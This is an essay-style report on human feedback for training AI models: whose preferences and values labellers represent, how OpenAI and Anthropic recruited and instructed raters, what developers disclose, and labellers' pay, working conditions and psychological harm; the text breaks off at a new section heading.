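Training favours printing the word if w is below 0.4 and masking it if w is above 0.4. The developer cannot determine from the labels which weight to choose.

The scores are also hard to compare. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.5 means that about 82 per cent of labellers would call the masked answer less offensive, but it doesn't measure how serious the offence is. An answer can therefore score worse for a mild fault that nearly every labeller objects to than for a grave one that few notice.

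Coyne points out that a single pipeline has the same problem, because a labeller making one overall comparison already weighs these considerations without showing how. That is a good reason to make the weights explicit. Coyne adds that developers can also ask whether to set the weights by extension, evidence or authority, but leaves the question open.

### Preferences, interests and values

Even when labellers know their role, they could be judging what a user wants, what would be good for the user or what is morally right. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. The table applies them to the case of a person who has lost a lot of money gambling and asks an assistant for a betting plan to win it back.

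| Target | What the assistant would do | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the betting plan | Literal obedience can miss what the person meant |
| Expressed intentions | Help the person recover the money, which is the purpose of the request | The intention may be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Support more betting, since the person keeps choosing to bet | People choose things that harm them or others, and learn to want less when they have little |
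| Informed preferences | Do what the person would want if rational and aware of the odds | Someone has to correct the observed choices, and an informed person can still want something harmful |
| Interests | Do what is best for the person, perhaps by giving advice on debt | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as stealing may be |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, which includes considering the family whose savings are at stake | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

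Clicks and similar signals are closest to revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that these are not enough, because a person may click on a link without valuing or benefiting from it. Gabriel objects more generally that data about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, because people can be mistaken.

Serving the gambler's interests rather than following their instructions protects them from a bad decision, but it also gives the developer more power to overrule them, because someone has to judge what is good for a person who has asked for something else. Gabriel therefore favours principles that let people direct the assistant within limits, such as a limit on harming others. Since reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing these principles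 rather than to find the true moral theory and build it in.

"Values" is also hard to turn into labelling instructions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls Gabriel's definition too vague and proposes defining values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A developer could then ask people about choices they have actually made and what mattered to them at the time.

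### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are useful information about values but the wrong target for alignment. People base their preferences on reasons, which a comparison doesn't record. One labeller might choose the masked lyrics out of respect for the people the slur targets, and another out of a dislike of swearing. They would disagree about a song full of swearing but without slurs, and a reward model couldn't predict this from their matching choices.

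Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone deciding between two careers may find neither better, yet a reward model must give each a number. Giving both the same number doesn't solve this, because if the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, and in hard choices it often doesn't.

People's preferences change, sometimes because they have learned something and sometimes because they have adapted to addictive or oppressive surroundings. A developer needs some standard other than the preferences themselves to decide which changes an assistant should respect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that preference data records what people preferred at one time, so a deployed model keeps following old preferences as its users and the world change.

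Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labellers rarely report what they want for themselves. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the user's instructions. On this view, RLHF already trains models towards a standard for assistants, and describing it as alignment with human preferences is a mistake, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop collecting comparisons. They suggest that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, put deeper values ahead of immediate requests when the two conflict, and refuse to harm others.

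They also accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They object to using such scores for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

One view is that when a model affects many people, those people should negotiate the standards it is held to. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether the model should do it, because copyright holders may reasonably object. Adding more users' preferences wouldn't answer that objection.

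People might not agree on any standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few rules is easier than ranking every possible outcome, and that people can use different systems where the effects on others are small. They also suggest following rules that people *would* agree to. This last reply is the weakest, because somebody has to decide what people would agree to. If the developer decides, labelling is extension again, even if the developer calls the result an agreement.

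### The case for many viewpoints

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that a varied group of labellers would make models more accurate as well as fairer. They draw on philosophers of science who hold that people's social positions affect what they notice, and that comparing viewpoints exposes mistakes. Primatologists, for example, long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males. This bias became apparent only when more women entered the field and noticed the active part females played.

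One unusual proposal is to stop asking each labeller to be balanced. A developer could instead ask some people to judge answers as liberals and others as conservatives, then combine their judgements to achieve balance. Labellers might find this easier than imitating neutrality, and the developer would see where the two groups disagreed.

The comparison with science supports only part of this. Scientists read and criticise one another's work, while labellers usually work alone and never learn why someone else chose differently. Combining their separate judgements would not reproduce the process that corrected primatology. González Barman and colleagues propose that labellers with different views discuss and revise their judgements, but this would take longer and cost more than ordinary comparisons.

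Variety among labellers can also conflict with expertise. A broad sample of the public is a poor source on drug interactions, so the three philosophers suggest giving more weight to labellers with relevant knowledge. They would exclude racist and sexist values from the labelling instructions, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding which values to rule out. Panels with varied members would write the instructions and handle disputes over them. Someone would still have to choose the panels, and the philosophers propose starting with obvious criteria such as age, gender, religion and nationality, then adding other criteria with experience.

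### Who has the right to decide

Developers have some claim to decide for themselves how their models behave. Coyne notes that a company's reputation depends on how its model talks to users, and that the company may have an interest in the model's output as a form of its own speech. These interests carry most weight for style and ordinary helpfulness, and less when the model's behaviour affects people who never chose to use it.

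Extension also makes responsibility clear. When a model causes harm, a company that made every decision can't blame a panel. The disadvantage is that a few unelected people set the rules for a very large number of users.

Calls to "democratise" AI are meant to address this, but people use the word in several ways. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research by Seger and colleagues, lists the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance. Free access to a chatbot democratises use without giving people any say in how the model behaves.

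In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in governing AI. Himmelreich argues that such participation isn't needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, can produce moral oversights, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. Himmelreich also thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it, and would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

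In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics of this kind. They consider eight sceptical arguments plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

The worry about resources applies to human feedback, since a representative panel costs more than a vendor's usual workforce and takes more of the public's time. The charge of duplication is less convincing here, because legislatures rarely decide questions such as whether a chatbot should print a slur when quoting a song, and many people wouldn't want them to. If the public has no say in such questions, the company will normally settle them alone.

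A panel adds democratic authority only if the company must follow decisions it dislikes. Otherwise the panel is giving advice, which may be valuable as evidence, but the company still decides. Outsiders could tell whether the panel's decisions were binding if the company announced in advance which questions the panel would settle, then published the panel's decisions and how the company acted on them.

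## Who is chosen to judge, and who instructs them

A company or its vendor usually recruits labellers, tests them, tells them what to look for and drops those whose work it finds poor. Each of these steps affects what the model learns. The best records of this process come from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who had helped train their early assistants.

### How OpenAI chose about 40 people

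OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. They judged each candidate on:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
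- agreement with the researchers' rankings of model answers
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven
- the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech

The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement and an average mark of six for the written answers, but treated both as rough guides. They wanted a team that covered many cultural groups but, for legal reasons, could not hire contractors by demographic group, so they asked about cultural groups instead.

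Screening candidates for agreement with researchers can greatly change who is hired. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80 per cent of test items, while the other half agree on 70 per cent. If the test has 100 items and a pass mark of 75, about 91 per cent of the like-minded candidates will pass, but only 16 per cent of the others. Roughly 85 per cent of the people hired will share the researchers' outlook. OpenAI's cutoffs were softer, so the real effect was probably smaller.

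Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, Americans made up 17 per cent, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a degree. These figures are only a rough guide to the team, because about half of it didn't answer and 22 per cent is about four people.

The labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, as often as the researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project did. The second group of labellers, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77 per cent of the time. So there is no sign that screening made the labellers more uniform, although a shared outlook could still have affected which answers they agreed on.

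To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. With about 33,000 prompts and 40 contractors, the average contractor ranked answers to more than 800 prompts. For most prompts, the researchers therefore couldn't tell whether a choice reflected a common view or one person's taste.

### What the instructions added

OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, revised them as they worked out what they wanted to measure, and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Even in the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, labellers could choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. They might have chosen differently if told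 to imagine a teacher or a close friend instead.

The instructions also told labellers not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the American one. Written rules like these can correct some assumptions regardless of who the labellers are.

Instructions to labellers can also introduce faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. If that is right, a more varied team with the same instructions could easily have produced the same fault.

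Lodoen and Orchard (2025) warn in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that unclear instructions can lower the quality of feedback and bias it systematically. They cite Parmar and colleagues, who found that the instructions for building a dataset can influence annotators in ways that make models look better than they are. This can happen when annotators follow the same instructions to produce the training and test data, because a model then scores well partly by learning the habits those instructions encourage.

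Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers, or clients who have ordered the data, often decide which values take priority. These people may not work directly with the labellers.

The choice of prompts also favoured the networks of OpenAI's employees, because for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with those employees. The labellers couldn't see where a customer would use an answer. OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

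### Anthropic's lighter filter

Bai and colleagues recruited mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried workers from other countries and thought the quality was considerably lower. This impression came from spot-checks, not a systematic study, but it largely determined which country's residents the model would learn from.

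The researchers looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had supplied about 80 per cent of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and didn't screen workers for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. They banned a few workers for very poor data.

The more common method uses gold-standard labels. Researchers carefully label a small set of examples, mix them into everyone's work, and check how often each labeller agrees with them. Because labellers don't know which examples are tests, they have a reason to adopt the researchers' judgement on every example.

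Anthropic couldn't easily use this method because its workers held open-ended conversations with the model. It tried having workers review one another's conversations, but those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the model's answers on those topics were harder to choose between. A company that drops workers for disagreeing with their peers may therefore lose the ones who raise difficult topics.

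A drawback of the lighter filter was that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues considered poor. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because training on many people's choices averages out some individual mistakes.

Anthropic let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but told them that lying isn't helpful and that the assistant should be polite and never condone obviously illegal behaviour. The detailed instructions included sample answers with comments such as "This is a terrible response".

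Anthropic later relied on a regular team of about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Upwork workers were paid by the hour, while the Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which encouraged them to work quickly. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the team's comparisons each week, so the method of payment affected whose judgement counted most.

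Surveys of labellers usually miss how unevenly workers contribute data. At least 143 people worked for Anthropic, judging by the number who answered its survey. If 20 of them supplied 80 per cent of the data throughout, those 20 averaged about 4 per cent each, while the others averaged less than 0.2 per cent. A prolific worker would then have had about 25 times as much influence on the data as one of the others, but each counts once in the survey.

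| | InstructGPT labellers (19 replies) | Anthropic, general workers (115 replies) | Anthropic, select workers (28 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |

Nobody in Anthropic's select group of workers was over 54, compared with one in six of its general workers. This might be because the researchers preferred the conversations of younger workers, or because Upwork's freelancers tend to be younger.

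### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can't repeat this analysis for current models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how developers hired and instructed labellers and how they filtered the data. Chalkidis scored each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given high-quality information, all of it about early models. The survey covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.

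| Models | What the survey found about labellers |
|---|---|
| GPT | A detailed account for InstructGPT, then nothing further on hiring from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude | A detailed account in 2022, then a short statement about data-work platforms |
| Gemini | Diversity of gender, age and ethnicity considered for "certain" projects, without saying whether these included comparisons |
| Llama | For Llama 2, tests of reading, writing and handling of sensitive topics, but no number of labellers or demographics; nothing on later models |
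| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing on hiring or preparation |

Even a fairly open account, such as Meta's for Llama 2, can leave out important details about the people who judged. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons, but the tests it described were for people who wrote example answers. Chalkidis couldn't tell whether the people who made the comparisons also took them.

Anthropic's later documents add little. Its 2024 system card for Claude 3 lists the tasks it gave data workers as choosing preferred answers, evaluating outputs and adversarial testing. Chalkidis found a similar statement in the 2025 card for Claude 4.

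Chalkidis suggests that companies may disclose less about human feedback because they are protecting trade secrets, now write more about reasoning and new abilities, have few new methods of collecting feedback to report, and rely more on AI-generated data. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the data itself, but a weaker reason to withhold the labellers' countries, ages and instructions, which OpenAI published in 2022 while competing in the same market.

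### From general workers to experts

Anthropic's early raters often preferred answers with broken web links, even though they had detailed instructions to be very suspicious of links. Raters who don't check a link are unlikely to catch a wrong drug dose. As models have improved, their remaining mistakes have become harder for non-specialists to find, and developers have turned to doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts.

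In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve the model's handling of mental health crises. Their work included writing ideal answers and rating the safety of the model's answers. When several clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so hiring experts still leaves the developer with many disagreements to settle. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about as often on general requests, but the tasks were too different to show whether clinicians are better at judging answers about mental health.

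Expertise is a good reason to give someone more influence over matters of fact. But when experts compare responses, they also make judgements that their training doesn't qualify them to make. A doctor can say how often a drug causes a serious side effect, but patients may be better judges of whether the benefit is worth the risk, and of how bluntly they want to be told. Even on matters of fact, a lawyer trained in California may know little about tenants' rights in Kenya. A company that replaces a general workforce with professionals gains accuracy but hears less from the people those professionals serve.

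Scoring guides increase each expert's influence further. Someone who makes a comparison judges only two answers, but an expert who writes a guide can affect the score of every answer that an AI judge later marks against it. If the expert leaves something out, the AI judge may miss it in thousands of answers. Developers could reduce this risk by asking patients or clients, and a second expert from another country, to review the guides.

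### Whether the labeller's identity changes the result

To find out whether different people want different things from a model, researchers have to recruit far more varied groups than OpenAI or Anthropic did. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a model, then held conversations on any subject, on their values or on a controversial issue. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100.

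PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check how their conclusions depend on who took part. Participants wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds made some difference to the topics they chose. Older participants, for example, were more likely to discuss elections, and younger ones to ask about relationships or finding a job. This makes the groups' ratings harder to compare, since they may differ because the groups asked about different things.

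The Community Alignment dataset, from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, addresses another problem, that ordinary comparisons offer people answers too similar to capture how much their preferences vary. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models.

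Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave their elderly parents for a better job abroad, and both of its answers recommend taking the job. A labeller who would put the parents first can only pick the better-written answer, so their recorded choice looks the same as that of a labeller who favours the job. Recruiting more labellers who put family first wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted models to give deliberately different answers, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy.

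Other evidence suggests that demographic differences can be small. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 550 people short dilemmas about everyday life. In one, a manager terrified of layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each of about 2,260 dilemmas. The researchers calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that showed a trait such as empathy.

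The groups' choices were very similar. English and American participants both chose the empathetic action 42 per cent of the time. Women chose it 41 per cent of the time and men 43 per cent. The youngest group, aged 18 to 34, chose it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 per cent in the older groups.

So for everyday advice in two rich English-speaking countries, a developer might not lose much by recruiting from one age group or sex. But the results are averages over many dilemmas, which can hide disagreement about particular ones. If women favoured empathy towards the frightened team and men favoured it towards a difficult colleague, the two groups could have the same average while disagreeing about both cases. Ten judgements per dilemma are too few to check this reliably. Few participants came from outside the United States and Britain, and the dilemmas weren't chosen to divide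 people by politics or religion, as many of PRISM's topics were. The two projects' results are therefore compatible.

### Comparing models' opinions with people's

Other researchers study the finished model to see whose views its answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

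Those models are now old, and newer research raises doubts about using questionnaires at all. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their own tendencies and to give advice. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but when people disagreed about a dilemma, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's answers to a poll may likewise be a poor guide to what it tells users.

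Their comparison of advice is more informative. When people were evenly split over a dilemma, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time on average. Even when at least eight out of ten people agreed, leading models sometimes recommended the opposite, and some did so in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. For example, nine out of ten people would have told the frightened manager to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

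If the labellers who trained these models were as divided as the participants, recruitment can't explain why the models nearly always give one answer. The cause is more likely how developers combine people's judgements and train on the result.

### Separating labellers, instructions and pre-training

Comparing a base model with a version trained further, as Santurkar and colleagues did, helps separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training. It can't show which part of the later training changed the model's opinions.

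The instructions, the screening or the example answers seem at least as likely as the labellers' own views to have shaped the opinions of OpenAI's models. Most of the labellers had degrees, as did the people whom the models came to resemble, but the OpenAI researchers who wrote the instructions and screened the labellers were highly educated too. Chalkidis likens the models' profile to that of technology companies' owners and skilled employees. Fewer than one in five of the labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were American, so their own party politics would be an odd source for the models' American liberal views.

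OpenAI tested its reward models on labellers whose judgments hadn't been used to train them. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, which suggests that swapping one group of its contractors for another would have made little difference. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result doesn't show what would have happened with a different kind of team.

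A better experiment would use one base model, one set of prompts and one set of candidate answers. Researchers would recruit two pools of labellers, write two sets of instructions, and train a separate model on the labels from each of the four combinations. The public should pay more attention to who writes the instructions if they account for most of the difference between the models, and to recruitment if the choice of pool does. Ouyang and colleagues called for research on the effects of instructions in 2022. A developer that already collects millions of comparisons could afford to run this experiment.

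### Diverse and representative pools

A diverse pool of raters contains many kinds of people, while a representative pool contains them in the same proportions as some population. Ideally, researchers choose the members of a representative pool at random. OpenAI's contractors came from at least ten countries, but they were not representative of the world or of ChatGPT's users. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, acknowledges that its raters included too many people aged 25 to 34 and may not have reflected the model's users.

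The PRISM dataset has participants from many countries but includes representative samples only for Britain and the United States. Its 1,500 participants average 20 per country, and most countries have fewer because the British and American samples are large. Even with 20 people, an estimate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. PRISM can therefore reveal views that an American team would miss, but it can't measure how common those views are in most of the countries it covers.

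*LaMDA* suggests broader recruitment or statistical corrections. A developer could, for instance, count each judgement from an under-represented group three times. This weighting works only if the pool has enough members of the group for their judgements to be typical of it, and it can't help if the pool has none, as with people over 54 in Anthropic's select team.

The developer must also decide which population to represent. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish among the company that trains a model, the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products, and everyone else the model affects. A sample that matches a chatbot's users would leave out people who don't use it, such as those who can't afford it or who are insulted in its replies to others.

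For some questions, even a representative sample is the wrong choice. Stiennon and colleagues argue that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, the labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. A random sample of 40 people, the size of OpenAI's team, has about a two-in-three chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. A developer that wants to know how a model's jokes sound to such a group has to recruit its members deliberately, so that they make up a larger share of the labellers than of the population.

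## Pay, working conditions and psychological harm

Recruiting labellers from more countries can make a model's training data more representative, but it can also mean hiring people where wages are low and few laws protect workers. Developers rarely employ labellers themselves, so a labeller's pay and safety depend on decisions by several companies.

### The supply chain

Developers usually buy comparisons from a data company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The data company may hire labellers itself, offer the tasks to freelancers on an online platform, or pass the work to an outsourcing firm with offices in a low-wage country. Scale's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, and its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Meta also owns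 49 per cent of Scale.

The developer decides how much to spend, what the labellers will read and when the project ends. The data company decides how much of the money reaches the labellers, whether to pay by the hour or by the task, and whether to pay for training. On a platform, software often hands out tasks, times them and blocks accounts. Freelancers supply their own computers and earn nothing when there is no work.

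Two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, and interviewed over 50 in depth. Outlier gave its projects code names such as "Cabbage Patch", and most workers didn't know which company would use their work. They had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and one said Outlier strictly forbade them to discuss who the client might be.

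A labeller in this position can't complain to the developer about missing pay or disturbing material, although the developer has the most power to change the project. The developer doesn't employ the labeller, but it chose the supplier, agreed the price and ordered the material, so it still bears some responsibility for the conditions.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known evidence on labellers' pay comes from a TIME investigation by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to label tens of thousands of lines of text. The labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's summary of the findings, *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build a tool for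 tagging harmful content.

OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the labellers took home. Sama said this also covered its premises, managers, quality checks and staff benefits. Perrigo reports that the legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, so the labellers' pay was close to an ordinary local wage for office work.

Perrigo explains that these labellers marked passages as violent, hateful or sexually abusive, and that OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that could keep such text away from ChatGPT's users. They did not compare a chatbot's answers, so the investigation does not cover the pay of the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. It does show that a developer's spending on safety can bring little benefit to the people who do the work.

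Perrigo's account of working conditions relies on four anonymous Sama employees. Their testimony establishes that some people had these experiences, but not how common they were.

### What an hourly rate leaves out

Advertised rates usually cover only part of a labeller's time. The average for all the hours someone works is:

effective hourly pay = advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

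John, a British man interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, joined Outlier at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective pay to $11.25 an hour, below the minimum. Counting their unpaid work, other Outlier workers put their hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are workers' own estimates, and Outlier didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about them.

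*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a US union, and the campaign group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said their employer paid them for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting would earn about $11.76 an hour.

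A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid (government health insurance for people on low incomes). Only 23 per cent had health insurance through their employer. The sample is small, the union is campaigning for these workers, and some respondents rate Google's search results rather than chatbot answers. The figures are therefore better evidence that some American labellers work in bad conditions than of what a typical one earns.

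When workers are paid by the task, their hourly pay depends on how long each task takes. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 25 cents, a task that takes one minute pays $15 an hour, but one that takes five minutes pays $3 an hour. A company that underestimates how long a task takes in effect cuts the hourly wage.

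Outlier pays by the hour, but its time limits have a similar effect. Workers who ran over the limit could give up or continue at a lower rate. On some projects they received nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. A teacher in the United States spent two hours correcting a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and faced losing all the pay.

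Such rules can also lower the quality of the training data. More than half of the surveyed American workers who had a target time thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A labeller with two minutes to compare two long answers has good reason to skip checking the facts, and may pick whichever answer looks better.

AFP reported that Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale told AFP that its rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both could be true if Scale counts only the time it expects a task to take, but an outsider can't check this without the company's records.

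### Expert rates and flexible hours

Experts can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. A lawyer on $400 an hour would earn in 57 hours what the median worker in the American survey earns in a year. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

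Advertised rates are often maximums, and they don't guarantee any number of hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about Mercor, follows Katya, a writer who had lost marketing work to AI. A recruiter's advert offered copywriting from $45 an hour, and Mercor later hired her to write model answers and scoring guides for a client that managers didn't name. She liked the work, thought the pay was good, and was saving for the deposit on a flat. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation.

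Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people in this kind of work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A high hourly rate is extra income for an employed lawyer who works a few evenings, but other workers need the next project to pay the rent.

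Some people value the work because they can do it from home at hours they choose. AlgorithmWatch found that the work particularly attracted single mothers and women caring for elderly relatives. The researcher Mira Wallis told its reporters about a woman who described all the difficulties of platform work, then added, "I know that I'm free."

In practice, labellers' freedom to choose their hours depends on whether there are enough tasks. A labeller in Portugal sometimes received an email at about one in the morning announcing new tasks, and woke up to find them gone. Companies could offer flexible hours and still pay for training and waiting, so flexibility doesn't justify leaving that time unpaid.

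### How violent and sexual material harms people

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, low mood and constant alertness. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, generally doesn't count seeing events on a screen as a possible cause unless the viewing is part of the person's job.

Labelling disturbing material can be harder to bear than coming across it online, because labellers have to study it. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP that workers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them. Text can also cause lasting distress. Perrigo reports that one of the Sama workers had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse that took place in front of a child.

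Most of the clinical evidence concerns content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama and classed 81 per cent as having severe PTSD. The moderators were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and the assessment had no comparison group. The results are strong evidence that many of these people were ill, but they can't show what share of all moderators are ill or how much of the illness the job caused.

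*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) surveyed content moderators. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. A survey taken at one time can't prove that the content caused the symptoms, but if it did, one would expect symptoms to increase with exposure, as the survey found.

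These findings apply only partly to people who train chatbots. A moderator may watch videos of real violence all day, while someone comparing travel plans sees none. The work most like moderation is adversarial testing, in which labellers try to provoke harmful answers. In court documents seen by AFP, people who had worked for Scale described having to talk to a chatbot about how to poison someone or commit suicide. Adversarial testers mostly deal with text, which may be less disturbing than video, but unlike moderators they have to think up the harmful requests themselves.

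The little direct evidence on this work is more reassuring. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic warned workers about the material and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Most who answered a well-being survey said they enjoyed the task. But people who found it upsetting may have left before answering, and workers could respond very differently on a platform that assigns topics and pays only for finished tasks.

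Some of the worst accounts come from data work other than comparing model answers. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography in Kenya for eight hours a day, then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with customers under invented identities. Asia developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties. The interview is important evidence about the industry that supplies AI companies, but it doesn't show how often comparing answers makes people ill.

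### Which protections help

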